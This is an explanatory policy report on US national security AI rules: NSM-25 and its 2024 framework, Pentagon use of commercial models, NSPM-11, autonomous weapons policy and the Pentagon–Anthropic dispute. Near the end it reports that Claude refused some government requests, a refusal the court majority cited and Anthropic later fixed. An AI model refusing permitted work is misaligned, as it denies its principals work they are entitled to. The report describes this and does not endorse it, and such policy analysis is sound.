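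The broad term was sensible, because a thief with a company's training code and methods might not need its weights. The intelligence agencies could also offer companies knowledge they lack about which foreign groups are trying to break in and how. But Biden did not set any security standard for AI companies, so a developer could receive government warnings and still leave its weights poorly protected.

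The working group on procurement had to recommend ways to speed up purchases, let companies without experienced contracting teams compete, and measure the safety and security of the AI that agencies bought. Biden wanted the Defense Department and ODNI to issue guidance that would help agencies buy general-purpose systems together and share them. CSIS credited the White House with choosing the right problems, but observed that officials had long known about these obstacles and had struggled to remove them.

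The memorandum required the Defense Department to list countries with which the United States could develop or use AI jointly, and the State Department to draft a strategy on AI norms. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS saw a tension between these efforts and the chip controls. Several governments already worried that Washington would decide alone who could have advanced AI, and some were responding by trying to build their own.

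### Did the memorandum ignore older AI?

CSIS concluded that NSM-25 "mostly ignores" the AI technologies of 2012–2022, such as face recognition, and is "squarely concerned" with frontier models. Section 1 supports this reading, as does the memorandum's emphasis on computing power, which matters much more for language models than for a target scanner. Sam Bresnick of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that the memorandum left out small models and drones' onboard computing hardware, although both have many military uses. He added that it did not name any military applications that the best models would make possible, and that these models' value for military decisions and logistics was still largely unproven.

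Section 4, on the government's own use of AI, gives less support to the CSIS reading. It mentions frontier models by name only once, in a passage about economies of scale. Its tasks on hiring, training and procurement concern "AI" in general, and the memorandum uses the definition of AI in Executive Order 14110, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The risks it lists include discrimination, surveillance and the use of systems outside the scope of their training, all familiar problems with narrow AI. CSIS acknowledges that the companion framework on risky uses covers all AI systems.

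The CSIS description is accurate about what was new in the memorandum, but it could mislead readers about which systems the rules covered. Biden directed most of the new investment and testing toward general-purpose models, but the rules on risky uses still applied to an agency's old face-recognition software.

### Limits of the memorandum

NSM-25 gave orders only to federal agencies. Companies could decline to submit models for testing, ignore advice on security or refuse to sell to the military. The memorandum also included no funding, and every task depended on money Congress had already provided. CSET's Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks with deadlines that were wholly or partly the responsibility of the AI Safety Institute, which he said lacked significant funding and staff.

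The memorandum's classified annex covers subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI, so outsiders could not judge the whole policy. Parrish and colleagues report that the American Civil Liberties Union worried about national security agencies being "left to police themselves". ITI, a technology trade association, praised the prominent role Biden gave the AI Safety Institute.

### What happened before Trump rescinded it

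The White House published the companion framework the day Biden signed the memorandum. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute formed a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, to test models for national security risks. On January 14, 2025, Biden went further than the memorandum on energy by signing Executive Order 14141, which offered federal land for large AI data centers. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same month, controlled exports of some model weights, the main kind of critical technical artifact.

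NSM-25 remained in force for more than 16 months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but the new administration did not treat all of it as policy. In September 2025, for example, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners, nearly the opposite of what the memorandum told departments to do. In July 2025, he also replaced Biden's order on data centers with his own, although both presidents wanted data centers built faster.

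Outsiders know little about the other tasks. Departments had to report their progress to the president by July 21, 2025, but Biden did not require them to publish the reports.

### How the Pentagon adopted general-purpose models

The Pentagon began studying language models before Biden ordered the memorandum. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to find out where generative AI could help the department and what could go wrong. In June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory opened an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, on the military's unclassified network. In December 2024, the department replaced Task Force Lima with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which received about $100 million to test frontier models. In mid-2025, the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

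Use of generative AI grew quickly after December 2025, when the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that only about 80,000 people had used generative AI when Trump returned to office (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and Mazol estimated that half a million did so almost every day.

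The larger figure counts everyone who has ever used the portal. It barely changed over the summer, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total in early July. The half million regular users, about a sixth of the workforce, are a better measure of how far the technology has spread.

Mazol described the earlier systems as "homebrew, bespoke models", which resembles the language of NSM-25, but Biden used "bespoke" for tools that each do one job. NIPRGPT was already a general-purpose chatbot, and it was homebrew only in that the military had assembled it. Much of the growth since 2025 therefore came from moving people from the military's own chatbots to better commercial ones, and from bringing in people who had used neither.

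GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's enterprise AI portal, began with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, all cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT was first used for planning, policy, logistics and other document-heavy work. Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. In May 2026, it had announced agreements with eight AI companies to work on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

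Most examples of how the models are used involve office work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent that a Pentagon team built in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The agent cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to the team's leader. An Army chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star helps recruiters work out which waiver an applicant needs. These results come from people who built or promoted the tools, and they do not show how often the tools make mistakes.

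Putting many kinds of information into one model also creates a security problem. In MeriTalk's example, given by a speaker from the software company Broadcom, a model combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans and works out which units will soon be unready to fight, a secret that none of the documents contains. Biden had anticipated something similar in NSM-25, where he told departments to consider that AI can extract hidden information from redacted and anonymized data.

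The shared models have not replaced specialized military systems. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone footage, had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. CSET's Emelia Probasco credited it with dramatically improving how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps directs artillery. It has far fewer users than GenAI.mil, but its uses are much closer to combat.

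Cost may also keep small models in use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same September conference as Mazol that the department lacked the computing capacity to put AI in everything. He wanted to cut running costs by matching the size of the model to the job. NSM-25 had emphasized the economies of scale of frontier models, and agencies do save money when many of them share the cost of buying, approving and maintaining one system. But a large model uses more computing than a small one on every request, so with 1.7 million people asking questions, using a cheaper model for routine forms may save more than sharing does.

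The department has been slower to build its oversight. By February 2026, its Responsible AI division had filled three of ten positions, according to a GAO report described by The Vanguard USA. A council that shares advice on responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy writing guidance on generative AI.

Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence", has also reached the Pentagon. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The term is also less useful for policy than the vocabulary of NSM-25 because it does not distinguish a frontier model from a drone's target scanner.

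### NSPM-11 and the end of NSM-25

Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, three days after he signed Executive Order 14409. He replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rests on four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The last two concern control over AI systems and limits on their use. On getting the technology into government, the two memoranda compare as follows:

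| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Speed up "responsible" use and revise the rules that slow it | Make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay" |
| Vendors | Simplify buying so that more companies can compete | Update buying within 120 days to bring in models quickly from multiple vendors |
| Computing | Plan government facilities for large-scale AI, speed up permits, share computing with researchers | Write a plan within 90 days for high-security AI facilities and a test range |
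| Securing AI companies | Make threats to the industry an intelligence priority and find weak points in supply chains | Form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days |
| Talent | Attract skilled foreigners, hire and train staff | Use special pay and hiring powers, train staff, create a reserve of outside experts |
| Definition of a frontier model | Performance near the cutting edge | None, although the text uses the word "frontier" |

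The Trump White House accused NSM-25 of encouraging "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The text does not support this, because Biden asked for a competitive market and "access to a wide range of AI systems". Under Trump, the Pentagon's own portal offered only Gemini for almost nine months. The addition of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 fits the new policy, NSPM-11, but officials had promised those models in December 2025, so the policy probably did not cause the change.

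Trump's plan for securing AI companies is more specific than Biden's. It allows agencies to share threat intelligence, help vet employees, jointly red-team models and improve data center security. It also adds malicious distillation to the threats covered, meaning that an outsider trains a model on large numbers of answers from another company's model. This doesn't require stealing weights, so protecting servers is not enough. Participation is still voluntary for companies, as it was under Biden.

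NSPM-11 also leaves more room for specialized systems. Agencies should normally adapt suitable commercial or open-source AI, but they may customize or build their own when security or the mission requires it. Trump told military and intelligence leaders to start exchanges where agencies could share models and data, much as Biden had wanted agencies to share general-purpose systems. The deadlines for these tasks passed on September 3 and October 3, 2026. NSPM-11 does not require agencies to publish the computing plan or the new buying procedures.

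Reactions differed mainly over how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* supported it as a way to speed up innovation and secure America's technological advantages.

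*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contains separate, more detailed assessments by two former officials. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, found "more continuity than change" in actual policy. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thought Trump had required both speed and safeguards. In his view, the purpose of Trump's memo, NSPM-11, is to manage the government's dependence on technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

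Horowitz is right about adoption, procurement and computing. Biden and Trump both wanted the government to get the best commercial models quickly, from several suppliers, with more secure computing and closer ties to the companies. Trump dropped the emphasis on skilled immigration and international norms, but the larger disagreements are about limits on use. Horowitz also questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

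To influence companies, Biden mostly offered help and asked for cooperation, while Trump made more use of the government's power as a customer. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract terms. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

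This pressure works against the goal of having many suppliers. Anthropic's Claude was supposed to join GenAI.mil, but the company refused to let the military use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI, whose model joined the portal, says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Horowitz asked how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

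Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label on September 25 and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. On October 27, Anthropic announced a 40% discount on Claude usage for federal, state and local agencies. A civilian benefits office can therefore buy a model that the Pentagon has ordered its staff to remove from national security systems.

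## The 2024 framework for national security uses of AI

President Biden also limited how military and intelligence agencies could use AI. In section 4.2 of NSM-25, he directed department heads to issue rules to their agencies for managing AI risks. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published the same day, contains the minimum requirements for those rules.

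The framework was the clearest exception to the shift toward regulating models. It covered any AI in a national security system, from a small face-recognition program to the largest language model, and an agency's duties depended on how the agency used the AI. It set no compute threshold and did not use the category of frontier AI models.

The framework covered national security systems, which M-24-10, the memorandum for civilian agencies, had left out. It bound the intelligence agencies, seven departments including Defense, State and Justice, and any other agency that used AI in such a system. It did not apply to basic research or to tests of a product that an agency was considering buying. As with M-24-10, nobody could sue the government to enforce it.

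### Prohibited uses

The framework barred agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised legal rights such as free speech,
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer,
- unlawfully disadvantage someone because of ethnicity, sex, religion or a similar trait,
- infer someone's emotions from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of staff who consent,
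- infer traits such as religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone,
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff,
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status,
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers,
- remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

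The nuclear rule has no exceptions. It covers both informing the president and carrying out an order, so an agency could not let AI alone decide that radar data showed an incoming missile. AI could still help a person interpret the data.

Several other entries are weaker than they look. Those on free speech and discrimination prohibit only what is already unlawful, and those on casualty estimates and intelligence reports set conditions for using AI but do not ban it.

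### High-impact uses and minimum practices

A use was "high-impact" if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, privacy, safety, democratic values or international norms. The framework also presumed that a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of any of these activities:

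- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action,
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other threat, where this could affect their safety, liberty, job or immigration status,
- determining someone's immigration status,
- anything on M-24-10's list of risky purposes, if it happened in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration,
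- work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon unintentionally,
- deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that could spread or damage critical infrastructure,
- producing finished intelligence analysis with AI alone.

Two of these entries concern weapons materials and cyberattacks, dangers that the White House's model-based measures also addressed. But the framework applied only when an agency itself used AI for this work.

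Agencies had until April 22, 2025 to begin following minimum practices for high-impact uses. Most of these practices, including risk assessments, realistic tests and independent reviews, were already in M-24-10. The framework added safeguards against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. It also required agencies to give staff a way to report misuse, and to get senior leaders' approval for uses that could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy.

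The framework left out M-24-10's duties to consult affected communities and to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Agencies still had to tell federal personnel, as far as the law allowed, when AI informed such a decision, such as denying a soldier access to classified information.

### Who could waive the practices

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for a particular AI system after consulting the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously impede critical operations, or do "exceptionally grave damage to national security". M-24-10 did not include the national security ground. The officer could not waive the framework's bans on certain uses.

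Each waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it. The officer had to report each waiver to the agency's leaders immediately and to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The officer could not delegate the power to grant waivers. The officer had to review all waivers every year and reassess one sooner if circumstances changed significantly.

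These rules would have made it hard to hide a waiver from senior officials. However, the national security adviser was only notified of waivers and did not have to approve them, and the officer who granted a waiver normally also reviewed it. The public would learn only how many waivers each department had granted and how many were active, whereas M-24-10 required agencies to publish a summary of each one.

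### Ranking surveillance targets with a language model

Suppose an intelligence agency has files on 20,000 people whose names came up in tips and intercepted messages, but only enough analysts to watch 200 of them. It wants a commercial language model to read the files and rank the people by how dangerous they seem.

The agency would first check the prohibited uses. It could not rank people highly solely because they had attended protests, but a model that used protest attendance as one of ten warning signs might comply. Compliance is difficult to check with a language model because it does not work from a fixed list of factors, and the explanation it generates for a ranking may not reflect how it produced that ranking.

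The agency would then decide whether the use was high-impact. The ranking largely determines whom the agency watches, so it is a principal basis for decisions that put people's privacy at risk, even though the agency might argue that the model only chooses which file an analyst opens first. If the ranking also influenced whom the agency classified as a suspected terrorist, the framework would normally presume that the use was high-impact.

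The framework told agencies to compare AI with the alternatives and not to use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks, but it did not set a limit on false alarms. Suppose an agency uses a model to choose 200 people to watch from a group of 20,000, of whom 100 are real threats. In a trial on old cases, the model's top 200 include 40 of the threats, while the analysts' usual method finds 25. The model does better, but the agency would still watch 160 people without good reason and miss 60 threats.

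Suppose also that 4,000 of the people belong to one ethnic minority and account for 80 of the 160 mistakes. The agency would be watching about 2% of the innocent people in that group, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. It would have to look for the cause of the gap and reduce any unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If the files had no reliable data on ethnicity, the chief AI officer might waive this check for a year.

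The 200 people would not learn about the model, because the framework required notice only to federal personnel. The agency's duties would be the same if it replaced the language model with a small statistical one.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The framework left the rules for AI in weapons to Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement once someone activates them, from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

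The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. Its main requirements are that

- commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",
- the people who authorize or operate a weapon follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement,
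- the weapon has performed reliably in realistic tests,
- any AI in it follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles.

Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it fields them.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that some news reports have wrongly described US policy as prohibiting them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" means someone must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a person approving each attack. For example, a commander could release drones over a stretch of sea where only enemy warships are sailing and let them choose which ships to hit.

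Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous phrase about appropriate levels of judgment when it revised the directive. It also objected that the text allows sales of such weapons abroad, which would end exclusive US control over them. The US government has defended the word "appropriate" as flexible. A system that shoots down missiles has seconds to react, while a drone hunting a person may have hours. This difference is a good reason to avoid one rule for every weapon, but the flexible wording also makes violations hard to identify.

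The directive has another gap. If the military used the model from the surveillance example to recommend people to bomb, and an officer approved each name, the model might not count as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. The 2024 framework partly addressed this gap, because a targeting recommendation could be a principal basis for a decision with serious risks to safety or human rights.

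### Self-policing and public reporting

The American Civil Liberties Union's complaint that agencies would police themselves applied to the framework, under which each agency decided which of its uses were high-impact, assessed them and granted its own waivers. Defenders could answer that secrecy limits how much outsiders can review, and that the framework gave a role to privacy and civil liberties officers, who already had statutory oversight duties. The framework also required procedures for complaints, including anonymous ones.

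There is little public evidence of how well agencies followed the framework, but a similar set of voluntary guidelines at the Pentagon has had mixed results. GAO surveyed officials working on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But four officials told GAO that the guidelines did not align with their project's requirements, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the AI continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo, but like the framework, they relied on departments to check their own work.

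The framework also required little public reporting. Agencies had to send the national security adviser an annual inventory of high-impact uses, but did not have to publish it. The public would get the waiver totals, any categories of risky use that a department had added, and yearly reports from oversight officials, minus classified material. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full list of surveillance tools would help the people under surveillance. But agencies could have published how many high-impact uses they had, or how many had failed a test, without revealing what any of them did.

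### Commercial models in surveillance and targeting

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued that debates about the risks of foundation models had concentrated on whether the models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In their view, this drew attention away from the existing use of AI for military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Commercial models train on personal data that could help an adversary find and track people, and putting such models into military systems gives attackers new ways in. The paper concludes that military AI and personal data may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

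This criticism applies well to the model-based measures because they focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The tests Biden ordered in NSM-25 would not have shown that a model was bad at telling a combatant from a farmer.

The criticism fits the framework less well, because the framework regulated surveillance and casualty estimates directly. But it applied only to the government's own use of AI, so it did not address the paper's concern about personal data in commercial models. It also did not require agencies to keep commercial models out of targeting, and NSM-25 encouraged agencies to adopt them. The better reply to the paper is that governments need to address both dangers, since a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen would be a serious problem even if every army used AI carefully.

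### NSPM-11 and the framework's replacement

When President Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, he also rescinded its "associated guidance", which ended the framework. The new memorandum did not immediately replace the framework's rules with anything as detailed:

| | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited purposes | Nine, with the nuclear rule the strictest | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
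| High-impact uses | General definition and a list | Left to a later policy |
| Safeguards | Minimum practices for high-impact uses | Rigorous testing and security measures for AI systems, with few details |
| Waivers | Let an agency skip a safeguard for up to a year | Let an agency keep a company it should drop for up to a year |
| Vendors | No rule against disabling systems | Must not be able to disable or degrade a system |
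| Public reports | Number of waivers, some oversight reports | None required |

EPIC objected that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. It also criticized a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the United States. Supporters can point out that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for obeying the Constitution and privacy laws. Congress endorsed human control over nuclear decisions in the annual defense law it passed in December 2024, which makes the loss of the nuclear prohibition less important.

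The main addition is Section 2(c) of NSPM-11, which directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Companies must also be unable to disable or degrade the system, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since an update during an operation could change how a model responds.

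Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts and subcontracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policies in section 2. An agency head can make an exception for national security reasons but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

The remaining rules were supposed to follow within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. Trump ordered

1. an update to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon would then review every year,
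2. a policy on AI in national security systems, as consistent as appropriate with OMB's 2025 rules for civilian agencies,
3. a classified annex.

### Have the new rules appeared?

The Pentagon had apparently not published a revised Directive 3000.09 by December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline. News outlets have not reported a new version, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. It is unclear whether the government has finished the policy on national security systems, and the public might never find out because the annex is classified.

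Congress may know more. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that a 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. Another law requires yearly reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

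Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the 90-day schedule in a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an accident could lead an ally to close its bases to American forces. DefenseScoop obtained the letter and reported on it in *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). House and Senate committees included autonomous weapons provisions in their drafts of the annual defense bill. The House draft required the Pentagon to update the directive but was less specific than the Senate's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

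The Pentagon has moved faster on the weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department plans to choose a commander by January 7, 2027 and have the command begin operating by October 1. The reported milestones do not include a new version of the directive. A delay is not necessarily bad for safety, because the old safeguards still apply while officials work on the new ones.

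In the meantime, agencies have only their own AI rules and older laws to follow for national security systems. Homeland Security's directive also covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, according to MeriTalk, and the department's chief AI officer can now waive the directive's prohibitions.

### Anthropic's two limits

NSPM-11's rules on vendors followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that had begun months earlier. Anthropic's Claude was already running in classified military systems. US forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report that cites Al Jazeera.

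The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, without Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. Both limits were stricter than the government's own rules. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, and the framework, then still in force, restricted surveillance but did not ban mass surveillance as such.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their commanders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Anthropic's case is stronger than it first appears, because what counts as lawful can change. Trump removed the framework's limits with a signature four months later, while a contract term would have lasted as long as the contract. But a company can also change its terms, and its executives are not elected.

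In late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it remove the limits. He called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. The Act lets the president put military orders ahead of a company's other customers. Whether the president could use it to make a company retrain a model or accept new contract terms is much less clear. The Pentagon did not test this in court and chose the supply-chain label.

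On February 27, Trump told all federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the designation, the Congressional Research Service reports. Hegseth made it formal on March 3 under two separate laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
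| Law | A military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. The appeals court distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (DOW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary title). The appeals court held that its statute did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

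The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The California court found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

The evidence of danger was fairly thin. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to push updates, and on Claude having refused some government requests, a problem Anthropic later fixed. Anthropic had also objected that one possible operation would break its terms of use. These facts might justify buying from someone else, but they are weaker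 grounds for making other defense contractors drop Claude too. The court nevertheless accepted that no milder measure would have worked.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could also use the law against any other domestic company whose restrictions on its technology conflict with what an agency wants to do. For now, the California injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

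On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

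A victory would lift the remaining designation, but the Pentagon might still not resume using Claude. It can choose other suppliers without calling Anthropic a risk, and section 3(b) of NSPM-11 separately instructs agencies to end contracts with companies that act against the president's policies.
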